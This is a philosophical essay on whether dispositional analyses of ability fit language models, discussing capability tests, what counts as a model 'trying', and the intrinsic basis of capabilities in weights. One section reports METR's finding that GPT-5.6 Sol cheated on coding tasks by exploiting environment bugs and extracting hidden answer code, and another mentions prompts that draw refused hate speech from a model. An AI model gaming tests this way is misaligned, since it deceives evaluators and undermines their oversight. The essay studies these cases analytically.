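In discussing free will, Kittle also holds that when several of a person's abilities match her actual circumstances, the one whose definition specifies the circumstances in most detail should determine what she can do. If someone like Black is watching Jones to stop him from choosing a bicycle ride, what Jones can do depends on whether he has the ability to go-for-a-ride-with-such-an-intervener-present. Jones never goes for a ride in any such case, so Kittle concludes that he lacks this ability and cannot do otherwise.

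The rule is sensible for Rachel, but it sets no limit on how much detail to add. We could keep adding details until the circumstances included the whole past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, nobody would then be able to do anything except what she actually does. Abilities relative to circumstances this complete are Whittle's all-in local abilities, and compatibilists deny that free will requires them. Whittle mentions an argument by Daniel Dennett and Christopher Taylor that we learn what someone can do by looking at similar cases, and learn nothing about it by looking at exactly the same case repeatedly. A compatibilist can therefore accept that abilities need circumstances and reject the rule that more detail always takes precedence. She would still need a reason to leave the intervener out of the circumstances.

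### Objections that also apply to an oven

Some of these objections matter only to people who want to know whether anyone is free or responsible. Ben, Jones and Olive's argument about which kind of ability responsibility requires doesn't apply to an oven, because people don't hold ovens responsible for what they do. Neither does the argument in *A Dilemma for Reductive Compatibilism* that a stimulus triggers a disposition, whereas an agent seizes or misses an opportunity. This argument, which is close to Clarke's objection that a vase's breaking is not up to the vase, is a serious objection to a theory of free will. But the paper explicitly allows that people can correctly describe a car as able to handle rough terrain because of its suspension and four-wheel drive.

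The distinction between having an ability and having the opportunity to use it is still useful for artefacts. A pocket calculator without a battery has the circuits for addition, but nobody can use it to add until it has one. In this case the distinction doesn't count against the dispositional analysis, because nobody has inferred from the circuits that the calculator is ready for use.

Kittle's point about circumstances applies fully to artefacts. Suppose a calculator adds correctly at room temperature but gives wrong answers in severe frost. For an accountant, the calculator can add, and frost would only mask that ability. A polar explorer needs a calculator with the ability to add in severe frost, which this one lacks. Both may be right, provided each states the circumstances she means.

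Whittle's question about masks and removers also applies here, as does the related question of where a thing ends. If the owner can unscrew the self-destruct mechanism from the oven, it seems natural to say that the oven could heat food but an attachment is preventing it. If the mechanism is built into the heating element, the oven cannot heat food at all. In some cases between these two, people will disagree about what the machine can do even when the facts about it are clear.

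A calculator never tries to do anything, so Vetter's examples of people who act without trying do not apply directly to it. The new dispositionalists' formula does not apply either until someone names another stimulus. Pressing the keys is the obvious choice. The resulting claim, "it would show the right total if someone pressed the keys for a sum", is neither trivial nor hard to test. But the fact that trying is the right stimulus for playing the piano does not justify this choice. Vetter's warning about carrying an analysis from one ability to another is at least as relevant when the second ability belongs to a machine.

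## What takes the place of trying in a language model

The formula "disposed to do A when she tries" has no obvious meaning for a language model. A user writes the prompt that starts the computation, and receiving a request is not the same as attempting to carry it out. If a pianist declines a request for an encore, her refusal doesn't show that she can't play. At least three things could take the place of trying: the request itself, a state inside the network that represents the task, or the fact that the output makes most sense as an attempt at the task.

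### Receiving a request

On the simplest proposal, a model is able to add if and only if it reliably gives the right sum when someone asks for it. This treats a prompt like the keys of a calculator. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) develops a more refined measure of this kind for models that accept images as well as text. It defines a model's capability on a task X as the probability of success when the tester controls the task's prerequisites:

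Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means that the model succeeds, and do(A = a) means that the tester puts the prerequisites into state a. For a sum in a photograph, one prerequisite might be reading the digits. The tester can supply nothing, the right digits or the wrong digits, and the paper calls the three resulting scores natural, intrinsic and resilience capability. A model that scores 60% with no help and 97% with the right digits has more trouble reading than adding. ("Intrinsic" here means independent of the listed prerequisites, which is not Lewis's sense of the word.)

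Scores like these count a refusal as a failure, and they count whatever follows a request as a response to it. But a network that hasn't been fine-tuned may continue "What is 58 + 67?" with another exam question. The missing answer is then weak evidence that the network can't add, just as the pianist's refusal is weak evidence that she can't play.

### Representing the task

Vihvelin counts an intention or desire as trying if it starts the action. The nearest counterpart in a network would be an internal state that represents the task and steers the output towards it.

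Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system must use the information. Their example is a network choosing a verb to agree with the subject of a sentence. To test the first condition, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's *activations* whether the subject is singular or plural. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular prompt. To test the second condition, researchers remove that information from the activations. If the network then starts choosing verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it was using the information.

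One could look for a representation of a task in the same way. Suppose each prompt contains two numbers and an instruction either to add or to multiply them. If a probe can identify the requested operation from the network's internal state, and changing that state turns the answer for 23 and 34 from 57 into 782, the state meets both conditions. The result could also help explain mistakes. A network that answers 782 when someone asks for the sum may have represented the wrong task and multiplied correctly, rather than added incorrectly.

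An attempt happens on a particular occasion, so this candidate belongs in the activations and not the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), similarly distinguish lasting representations stored in the weights from temporary ones that arise in response to a prompt.

A model can represent a task without attempting it. A model that declines to write a break-in program has presumably represented the request and used the information in that representation to produce the refusal, but it has not attempted the task. To count the representation as part of trying, we would have to add that it leads towards carrying out the task, and this requires some account of which outputs count as attempts. Goldstein and Levinstein find a similar gap. They think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they leave open whether these models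 have robust dispositions to act.

### Output directed at a task

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to. They explain what a model is "trying" to do as the purpose that best makes sense of its output.

For any ability, a tester must decide what to ask and what counts as success. To test whether a model can add positive two-digit integers, the tester can use a pair of them as each *query* and count an output as a success if it matches the pair's sum. A prompting strategy then turns the query (23, 34) into a prompt such as "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its architecture and weights compute, and they treat the prompting strategy and sampling method as *background conditions*.

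On their analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across queries, the model succeeds at the task if its output is best explained as directed at the task.

Without the part about explanation, this would be what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in some conditions. They think most people who build and test models assume something like this. They object that success can be a coincidence. They imagine a man, Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries by their condition. The forgeries happen to be the battered ones, so he is always right, but he isn't detecting forgeries. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by relying on simple cues such as shared words.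 When they built examples in which the cues pointed to the wrong answer, its performance fell.

To find out whether an output is directed at a task, Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two conditions:

- If the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task, the output changes.
- If the tester changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to the task, the output stays the same.

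Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, so the answer should change. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is an irrelevant change, so the answer should still be 57. A model can count as trying to add even when it fails. One that never carries will answer 115 to 58 + 67, but its answers still vary with the numbers and not with the wording.

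### "Whatever I ask, output 57"

Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but it is not evidence that the model can add. If the tester replaces 23 with 24, the model will presumably still answer 57, so the output fails the first condition. The model is more likely repeating the number in the instruction. The tester can check this by replacing 57 with another number, which should change the answer, and by replacing "output" with "say", which should not.

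In a second example, the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to produce 57. This output should fail the second condition, because it will probably change when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+". But if the model chooses evenly among the eleven whole numbers, 57 will come up again one time in eleven, so the tester should try several rewordings.

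A prompt that always says "output 57" would fail an ordinary test with many different sums, because 57 is the answer for only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But suppose that software works out each sum and inserts the answer, so that the prompt says "output 57" for 23 + 34 and "output 58" for 24 + 34. Harding and Sharadin would count this as a prompting strategy, since they allow any function from queries to inputs. A model that can only copy numbers would then get all 8,100 sums right, and the orthodox analysis would imply that it can add.

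The perturbation test detects this trick only if the tester changes the question and leaves the instruction alone. If she lets the software write a new instruction to match the new question, the output will change as it should, and the model will seem to be adding when it is only copying. Harding and Sharadin also say that testers should use only changes that the model could encounter in deployment. In a product whose software always inserts the right answer, the model would never encounter a new question with the old instruction. They might say that the model has an ability specific to that product. They say this of Kevin when an auctioneer shows him only vases that he has already memorized. But here the software does the addition, so it seems wrong to credit the model with it.

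### Discarding outputs that are not attempts

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure for testing models:

1. Decide what the task is and what counts as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide whether each output is directed at the task, and discard those that are not.
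5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks it.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums, declines to answer 400 and gets 588 of the other 600 right. Its score is 58.8% if refusals count as failures and 98% if they are excluded. The second figure is a better estimate of how well the model adds when it does add.

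The distinction also separates two ways that changing a prompt can affect a model. According to Harding and Sharadin, including a few worked examples helps partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting the task.

The score is weaker evidence when fewer outputs remain. If only five remain and all are right, a model that succeeds half the time would have done as well about 3% of the time. If none of the five sums involved a carry, they are little evidence of how the model would do on the other 995. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, but their definition sets no minimum. Read literally, it has the same problem as Fara's example of a toaster oven that nobody switches on. If a prompt makes a model always write "banana", the model never attempts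 to add, so it never fails an attempt and would count as able to add. A tester therefore has to require enough attempts, on sufficiently varied queries, before applying the fifth step.

The test also mishandles chance slips. Suppose the earlier model that gets each sum right with a probability of 0.97 answers 970 of 1,000 sums correctly. If the tester rewords each question once, about 941 of the correct answers will stay the same, but nearly all of the 30 wrong answers will change, since the model will usually get the sum right the second time. The test therefore discards almost every error as a non-attempt, and the model's score rises to nearly 100%. The model that fails whenever every column carries will keep its score of 97% if it makes the same mistakes in both wordings.

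This result is wrong, because a clerk who makes a slip while adding is still adding. A tester could avoid it by applying the test to the model's most probable answer instead of a random sample. This would fix the test without changing the definition, and Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way of applying their definition. They also point out other limits. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. A test of behaviour also cannot distinguish two tasks that call for the same outputs in all conditions. They suggest that researchers may have to examine the model's internal states in such cases. An internal state could then be evidence of what an output is directed at, even if trying does not consist in being in that state.

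### Some conditions and no intrinsic basis

This analysis resembles Vihvelin's but treats trying differently. Vihvelin holds that trying comes before an act and helps to cause it, whereas for Harding and Sharadin, whether a model is trying to do something depends on what best explains its output. Trying is therefore not a stimulus to which the output is the response. In this respect, their analysis is closer to Sosa and Greco's view that competent people succeed at a thing when they do it at all, and Vetter's objection to that view applies to some tasks. An output best explained as directed at insulting someone will nearly always be an insult, so the conditional is almost trivially true for that task. It is not trivial for addition, because an output directed at giving a sum can easily be wrong.

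Harding and Sharadin's analysis is also less demanding about circumstances, since it requires only that *some* set of background conditions brings out the ability. Vihvelin's 2013 account requires success in a suitable proportion of test cases, and Fara's requires every exception to be permissible. Harding and Sharadin require less because the best conditions for one model may hinder another, so a poor result may be due to the prompt. This standard suits dangerous capabilities, such as writing programs that break into computers, but it is too weak for ordinary uses, because a customer who doesn't know the right prompt will get wrong answers. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a second kind of claim, about what a model can do in a particular deployment. Someone making such a claim holds fixed whatever the user cannot change, such as the sampling method, and varies only the rest.

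Finally, the analysis contains no clause about an intrinsic basis. Harding and Sharadin say that Kevin's competence depends on features of his own cognition and stays the same when the lighting changes. But their definition doesn't require the model itself to contribute everything, apart from the stimulus, that success depends on. The background conditions could include software that passes sums to a calculator, and a model that only passed them on might then count as able to add. A tester could rule out calculators for this task, as Vihvelin could rule out Vetter's trampoline, but the reason would be that the calculator, not the model, does the adding, and a clause about intrinsic properties was meant to capture that reason.

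### When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that showed how much can depend on what counts as an attempt. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

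METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model that it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon varied enormously with the treatment of such runs:

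| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

Discarding the runs resembles the fourth step of Harding and Sharadin's procedure. The hidden answer plays the same role as the number in "output 57". If someone changed the programming problem but not the hidden answer, a model that was copying would presumably submit the same answer, so its output was not directed at solving the problem. The resemblance is imperfect because METR's definition also covers a model that solves the problem by a forbidden method. Whether such a run is an attempt depends on whether the rules are part of the task.

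Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, cheats in six runs, and solves the problem honestly in three of the other four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 75% if they are discarded, and 90% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures puts the task beyond the model's 50% horizon, while either of the other choices puts it within. If the model cheats in all ten runs, discarding them leaves nothing to score. METR had this problem with several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

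When testing whether Sol can write software of a certain length, it is right to discard the runs in which it cheated, because a copied answer provides little evidence about programming skill. Discarding them may still bias the result. If Sol cheated mainly on problems it could not have solved honestly, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Counting the discarded runs as failures would understate its ability if it also cheated on problems it could have solved. A customer who wants working software has good reason to prefer METR's usual method, which counts these runs as failures, because she gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can defeat a test's safeguards should count the same runs as successes.

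METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Harding and Sharadin's analysis suggests that a tester could vary the prompts and task wording, which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats, until there were enough honest attempts to score. Harding and Sharadin would also have the tester report how often the model attempts the task, which is a fact about its propensities and not its ability.

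### A model that never attempts the task

Harding and Sharadin themselves raise a harder case. Developers often fine-tune a model on human ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from producing hate speech. Suppose this training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, in which case the analysis implies that it kept the ability, even though it would be natural to say that the training had removed it.

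This is Lehrer's objection again, applied to a model instead of the man who cannot choose a red sweet. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional is definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying". Their procedure doesn't settle the matter either, because its fourth step would discard every output and leave a tester with no attempts to assess, as METR had none for some long tasks.

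They suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' added condition that some suitable act must be practically available. For a language model, they measure an act's availability by the total probability of all outputs that would count as performing it, given the prompt and the other conditions. An ordinary model that refuses to write hate speech, but writes it when given a cleverly written prompt, keeps the ability because that prompt makes the act available. The perfectly trained model loses the ability, since the act isn't available under any prompt.

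These results seem right, but the amendment that produces them has drawbacks. The standard way of turning a network's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so one has to decide how improbable an act must be to count as unavailable. Some sampling methods exclude improbable tokens altogether, so a change of sampling method could make an act unavailable without any change to the network. The amendment also makes ability depend partly on how likely the model is to attempt the task, although the conditional was meant to keep the two separate. Two networks could contain the same machinery for producing hate speech and differ only in whether anything activates it, much as the comatose Betty, whose nerves still work, differs from a woman who is awake. A user who can only write prompts has reason to say that the perfectly trained model can't produce hate speech, while an engineer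 who could reactivate the machinery by changing a few weights has reason to describe it differently.

### Abilities or only dispositions?

A critic may object that none of this is trying, and that a model therefore has dispositions but no abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves abilities for agents, so the objection succeeds on that usage if models are not agents. Harding and Sharadin call language models non-agents for convenience, but they intend their analysis to work whether or not models are agents.

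In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. In his view, a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how a language model works, and randomness in sampling doesn't turn its outputs into choices. He holds that the outputs are not commitments the model owns, that reasons do not guide them, and that any aims or meanings we find in them are derived rather than the model's own.

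Keshet is right that a model hasn't changed its mind if a random draw makes it answer 57 on one run and 58 on the next. But a complete mathematical description of the model doesn't show that its output isn't directed at anything, just as a complete physical description of a clerk's brain wouldn't show that she wasn't adding. His conclusion also concerns responsibility, and saying that a model can add doesn't imply that anyone may blame it for a wrong sum.

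On the other side, Millière and Buckner report an argument by Cappelen and Dever, which starts from people consistently describing language models as answering questions. Answering is an action, and they argue that it presupposes beliefs and intentions. If so, a model that answers "57" is exercising an ability in the full sense. The everyday description seems too weak to support this, since people also say that a satnav told them to turn left. Under Patrick Butlin's more demanding standard, an agent learns to select outputs because they help achieve a goal over several steps. According to Millière and Buckner, many systems that combine a language model with memory and tools arguably meet this standard. A model that answers one sum and stops gives little evidence of agency in this sense.

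Goldstein and Levinstein discuss interpretationism, a view closer to Harding and Sharadin's, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive, because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as promoting goals. Harding and Sharadin require much less. On their view, an output can be directed at adding 23 and 34 even if the model has no lasting goals and will do something quite different after the next prompt.

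Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional abilities, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also helps to locate the disagreement. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but lacked the control that an intentional ability requires. A program that picks tokens at random has the simple ability to print "57" after "23 + 34". A model that passes Harding and Sharadin's test has more than this simple ability, because its answers depend on the numbers in the right way. It may still lack an intentional ability, if that requires an agent who means to add.

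Vetter observes that people need to know their own abilities to deliberate and plan, and that refraining from an act requires the ability to perform it. If a model's capabilities were only dispositions, a developer or user could still plan around what it will do, whether or not the model deliberates. It is less clear whether the model could refrain from anything. A model that declines to write a program for breaking into computers may be disposed to write one under another prompt, but that disposition alone does not make its refusal an act of restraint.

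The critic is also right that a bare disposition has no standard of success. A glass that survives a blow hasn't failed at anything, while a person who sets out to add 58 and 67 and writes 115 has failed at what she was trying to do. In the first step of Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester decides what the task is and what counts as success. The same output could be a failed addition in one test and a correct example of forgetting to carry in another. For a model without aims of its own, "it can add" is a claim about how reliably its outputs meet a standard people have chosen.

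## Whether the weights are the intrinsic basis of a model's capabilities

People choose the standard for a model's arithmetic, but some feature of the model determines how reliably it meets that standard. If a capability is a disposition, that feature is its basis, and the weights are the obvious candidate. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capabilities as dispositions. According to the paper, the causal basis of mathematical capability is a model's parameters (its weights) and architecture, which combine with a problem to cause a right or wrong answer.

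There is a good case that the weights are the intrinsic basis of a model's capabilities. They are part of the model, not the user. They do not change between questions, so they can explain how an ability persists when the model is not using it. Copying the file reproduces them exactly, so two copies of a model are better duplicates than any two glasses from the same production line. The weights also help cause every output. If a trained and an untrained network have the same architecture, prompt and sampling method, only the trained one will add, and the two differ only in their weights.

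On Lewis's analysis, the basis must be intrinsic, must produce the response if the model keeps it, and must include everything that the model itself contributes. A property can therefore make a difference to the response without being the basis.

### Numbers in a file and states of a machine

Weights are numbers, and numbers don't cause anything. Harding and Sharadin nevertheless identify a model with its architecture and weights, or, as they also put it, with the function these compute. They leave out the hardware because people who say what GPT-4 can do rarely mean what it can do on particular chips. They consider this choice largely a matter of convention and allow that someone could instead make claims about a model on specific hardware.

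For Lewis's purposes, it matters whether we identify the model with its function or its weights. A function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. If we explain a model's ability to add by saying it computes a function pairing "23 + 34 =" with a high probability of "57", we only restate the ability. Different weights can also compute the same function. For example, an engineer can reorder the units within a layer, along with their weights, without changing any output. For the weights to be the basis, the model must be at least an architecture with particular weights.

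Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues argue in *Capabilities* (2024) that even this is too abstract to have capabilities. They use Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme for classifying the things that databases describe, and define a capability as a disposition whose realization some organism or group has, or once had, an interest in. In this scheme, a thing can gain or lose a disposition only by changing physically. Salt, for example, loses its solubility only if its lattice changes. Having tenure is not a disposition, because an assistant professor can gain it when somebody signs a document. On their view, code has no capabilities because it is a pattern that can exist in many copies and has no material parts. Saying that an algorithm can do something is shorthand for a claim about hardware running it.

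A remark in *Finkish Dispositions* helps to reconcile the two positions. Lewis points out that when we call a property a cause, strictly the cause is a thing's having that property. The answer is caused in part by a server's memory being in a state that its program reads as 0.37, so the number itself doesn't need to cause anything. That the memory is in such a state is a physical fact about the server, but not about the memory chip alone, since another program might read the same state as part of a photograph. So having these weights is an intrinsic property only of something that includes the processor and the program as well as the memory.

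This affects how we should describe a model that its developer has locked away. Beverley and colleagues hold that an undamaged heater keeps its function even if someone encases it in concrete. A server locked in a vault with the weights loaded is like that heater. A disconnected drive that holds only the weights is more like the heater's blueprint. The claim that the model on the drive can add may still be true, but it is a claim about any machine that ran the weights correctly.

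Servers with different chips can have different physical bases for the same capability, just as a glass and a biscuit have different bases for fragility. Harding and Sharadin's convention is therefore mostly harmless. It is not perfectly accurate, because chips that round numbers differently or add them in a different order can produce slightly different probabilities, which may change the answer when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. If a model had a capability on some types of chip but not on others, we would have to ascribe that capability to the machine.

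### What stays the same during an answer

Dispositions can take time to manifest. Lewis mentions processes of accumulation, such as tiny cracks forming in a glass. If the basis disappears before the process is complete, the response does not occur. A language model may take thousands of steps to write a long answer, one for each token. In ordinary use the weights stay the same throughout, so the model keeps its basis until the answer is complete.

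But the surrounding software can change which weights are in use. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a single conversation can involve different models if the system routes some questions to a standard model and others to a reasoning model. Lewis describes a similar case, in which striking a glass would immediately replace the basis of its fragility with a different one. The glass would still break, but not because of the fragility it had before the blow. Suppose a chat service uses a standard model until it detects arithmetic, then switches to a reasoning model. The service answers correctly, and the standard model might have done so too, but testing the service with sums doesn't show whether the standard model can do arithmetic.

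Unlike the weights, the activations change as the text grows. They make up the network's working state, and the software usually stores some of them for later steps. When a model answers a simple sum, this state is part of the process, like the cracks in the glass, and not part of the basis of the ability. But suppose a user writes "a ★ b means a + b + 1" and asks for 23 ★ 34 ten messages later. The model can answer 58 because its working state depends on the definition. In a new conversation without the definition, a model with the same weights could not answer reliably.

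So whether the model can compute ★ depends on what we count as the model. Philosophers have drawn the relevant distinctions while asking what an AI system's mind or self would be, if it had one. *Where is the Mind?* discusses David Chalmers's distinction between models, which are abstract and do not change, and instances, which change during a conversation. A *virtual instance* is a model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), one candidate for what "I" refers to in a chatbot's output is the architecture and weights together with the suspended state of a single conversation.

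An instance in this sense has a basis for computing ★, although the model does not, much like a person who has just heard a telephone number and can dial it for the next minute. One could also leave the working state out of the basis and treat the whole conversation so far as the stimulus, since the weights and the text together determine that state. The model would then have the less impressive disposition to answer 58 when given both the definition and the question. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so a tester can use either, provided she doesn't credit the model with something that only the instance has.

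If a system instead kept adjusting its weights while in use, its capabilities could change from one day to the next, so a claim about them would need a date. Lewis's formula allows for this, since it concerns what a thing is disposed to do at a particular time. The formula is harder to apply if the weights change while the system is answering. Suppose the system can solve a new kind of problem only because reading the problem adjusts its weights. If it kept all its weights as they were, it would fail, just as a glass would not break if it could not deform. The complete set of weights therefore can't be the basis. A better candidate is the system's own rule for adjusting its weights, together with the features of the weights that the adjustment doesn't change. If an engineer made the adjustments from outside, the system would lack the ability until the engineer had made them, like the novice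 pianist whose nerves a surgeon is ready to rewire.

### When the prompt contains the method

How much the model has to contribute depends on the prompt. The prompt "58 + 67 =" states only the problem. A longer prompt might also tell the model to start with the right-hand digits, explain when to carry, and include a table of all the sums of two digits. The writer of the longer prompt knew how to add and supplied the method, so the model only has to read digits, look up entries and keep track of the carry.

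Telling a model to work step by step may improve its answers, but the instruction contains no information about addition, so the method for adding still has to come from the model.

Lewis's analysis can take either prompt as the stimulus. A model may be disposed to give the right sum when the prompt includes the method but not when it contains only the problem. Calling this simply an ability to add would be misleading. A person who can do long division only with a sheet of instructions in front of her has the ability to follow the sheet, and we would normally mention the sheet when describing what she can do.

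A tester can find out whether the model needs the instructions by removing them. If she instead changes them to tell the model never to carry, and it answers 115 to 58 + 67, it is probably using the method in the prompt. It may still have a method of its own, just as a pupil who can add may follow a silly instruction.

### One transformer for every computable function

A mathematical result shows how far the prompt's contribution can go. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives its value for every input. They call the transformer Γ. For every computable function φ there is a prompt π_φ such that, for every input x:

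readout(generate(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, the dot joins those tokens to the prompt, "generate" is the text that Γ produces, and "readout" extracts the answer from that text. Γ is the same for every function, and the prompt for a given function is the same for every input.

Qiu and colleagues designed Γ's weights by hand instead of training them. The prompt is a program for a simple imaginary machine with two tapes, each a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. The program can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell contains, and halt. For example, the following program changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0:

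1. If the current cell contains 1, jump to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

If the cell contains 0, Γ records that the condition for jumping was not met, then that it wrote 1, then that it halted. In longer programs, Γ computes the current state of the tapes from this record. Γ needs the written steps because earlier work had shown that transformers without them can't even determine whether the number of 1s in a string is odd.

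Qiu and colleagues explain why the result is not a trick. Γ has a finite number of weights, so it can't have memorized infinitely many functions. The prompt is also finite, so it can't list the answers to infinitely many inputs. "Tokenize" and "readout" are too fast to be doing the computation themselves, because their running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input or output, and many functions take longer than that to compute.

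Harding and Sharadin's definition allows any prompting strategy, including one that supplies a program. With an addition program as its prompt, Γ always gives the right sum. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when someone rewrites the program without changing what it computes, so they would plausibly pass the test for being directed at addition. By this definition, then, Γ can add, and by the same reasoning it can multiply, play perfect chess and compute anything else that is computable.

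If the weights are the basis of all these capabilities, then they all have the same basis. But the weights make Γ an interpreter, which carries out whatever program it receives, and everything specific to addition or chess is in the prompt. For the same reason, Γ would be little help to someone who wanted it to do something dangerous. To write the prompt, she would need a program for the task, and she could run that program on any computer.

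The proof does not show that any trained model works like Γ. It also assumes exact arithmetic. The number of bits Γ needs to store its intermediate results grows only logarithmically with the length of the computation, but it does grow, so a chip with fixed precision could run Γ correctly only up to a certain length. Γ as a mathematical object therefore has dispositions that no physical copy has. Still, a trained model that follows long instructions well resembles Γ to some extent, and its success on a task is weaker evidence about what its weights contain when the prompt supplies more information.

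### Adding with random layers

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) tests how much of a network needs training. The experiment bears on whether, as one might expect, training has put the capability into the weights of an ordinary trained network, unlike Γ. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and adds another list that represents the token's position. The middle layers transform these lists, and an *unembedding* turns the final list into a score for each possible next token. Zhong and Andreas gave the middle layers random weights, left them unchanged, and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding.

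With two middle layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, these networks typically reached 100% accuracy at adding ten-digit numbers. The digits were in reverse order, which makes carrying easier for a network that writes one digit at a time. The networks also reached 100% at finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 199, finding an item in a list, and checking whether brackets balance. With lists of only 16 numbers, accuracy at ten-digit addition fell to 26.6%. With lists of 1,024, training the embeddings alone was enough for ten-digit addition, but training the unembedding alone gave 27.3% accuracy.

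Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network can already do these tasks "up to a choice of encoding scheme". This qualification matters because a sufficiently clever encoding might perform most of the computation. Their other experiments suggest that the encoding didn't perform all of it, because random layers limited what the networks could learn. In one test, a smaller network with random layers memorized under 5% of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained network of the same width memorized about 80%. In another, a random network with lists of 512 numbers predicted the text of simple stories only about as well as a fully trained one with lists of 32. The random layers seem to contain enough structure for addition but much less of what fluent writing requires.

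The results were consistent across ten sets of random weights, so a single set of middle layers could presumably support all four tasks, with different embeddings for each. These layers would then resemble Γ in that the same weights would contribute to every task and the encoding would determine which task the network performed.

Whether the untrained network can add depends on what we count as part of it. Harding and Sharadin count the embeddings among the model's weights, so training them produces a different model, and the original one can't add. But they treat the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, as a background condition. If we treated the embeddings as another means of presenting the question, like the tokenizer, the untrained layers would already have the ability. We can't use Lewis's analysis to choose between these descriptions, because it applies only after we have said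 which thing has the disposition.

### One basis for adding and translating

In many networks, nearly every weight is used to calculate every token. Because the basis must be complete, it tends to include all of them, and an ordinary model's ability to add then has the same basis as its ability to translate. This is a serious problem if a capability is identical to its basis, since adding and translating would then be the same property of the model, which is absurd. On the view Lewis preferred, a disposition is the property of having some suitable basis, so different dispositions can share one. For example, the freely moving electrons in copper help explain why it conducts both electricity and heat.

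A shared basis is therefore possible, but it explains very little. This doesn't matter for measuring a capability, which Voudouris and colleagues propose to do by holding the system fixed and finding out how its probability of success changes with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. They point out that this doesn't require understanding the mechanism. With the same weights, a model's success rate could fall steeply in addition as the numbers got longer but hardly at all in translation as the sentences got longer, and a user could rely on both results. But an engineer who wanted to remove one capability without damaging the other would need to know more than that both depend on the weights.

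We can make the claim about weights more informative by counting a model as able to add only if it succeeds when the prompt names the task without giving the method. Limiting the prompt's length would not exclude prompts that give the method, because a program for addition can be short. Imagine another transformer that works like Γ but also has a library of programs in its weights, so that it needs only the word "add" and two numbers. Γ fails on this prompt, but the other transformer succeeds because of the addition program in its weights, which is the sort of basis we were looking for. Worked examples are a borderline case, since a few solved sums may tell the model which task to do or may show it how to carry.

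Another way is to restrict the basis to the weights that matter for adding, excluding those that matter for nearly everything the model does. Researchers look for such parts of networks, which they call circuits. This relaxes Lewis's requirement of completeness, but there is a good precedent in how we explain human abilities. A pianist's heartbeat contributes to her playing, but we don't mention it when explaining why she can play and her neighbour can't.

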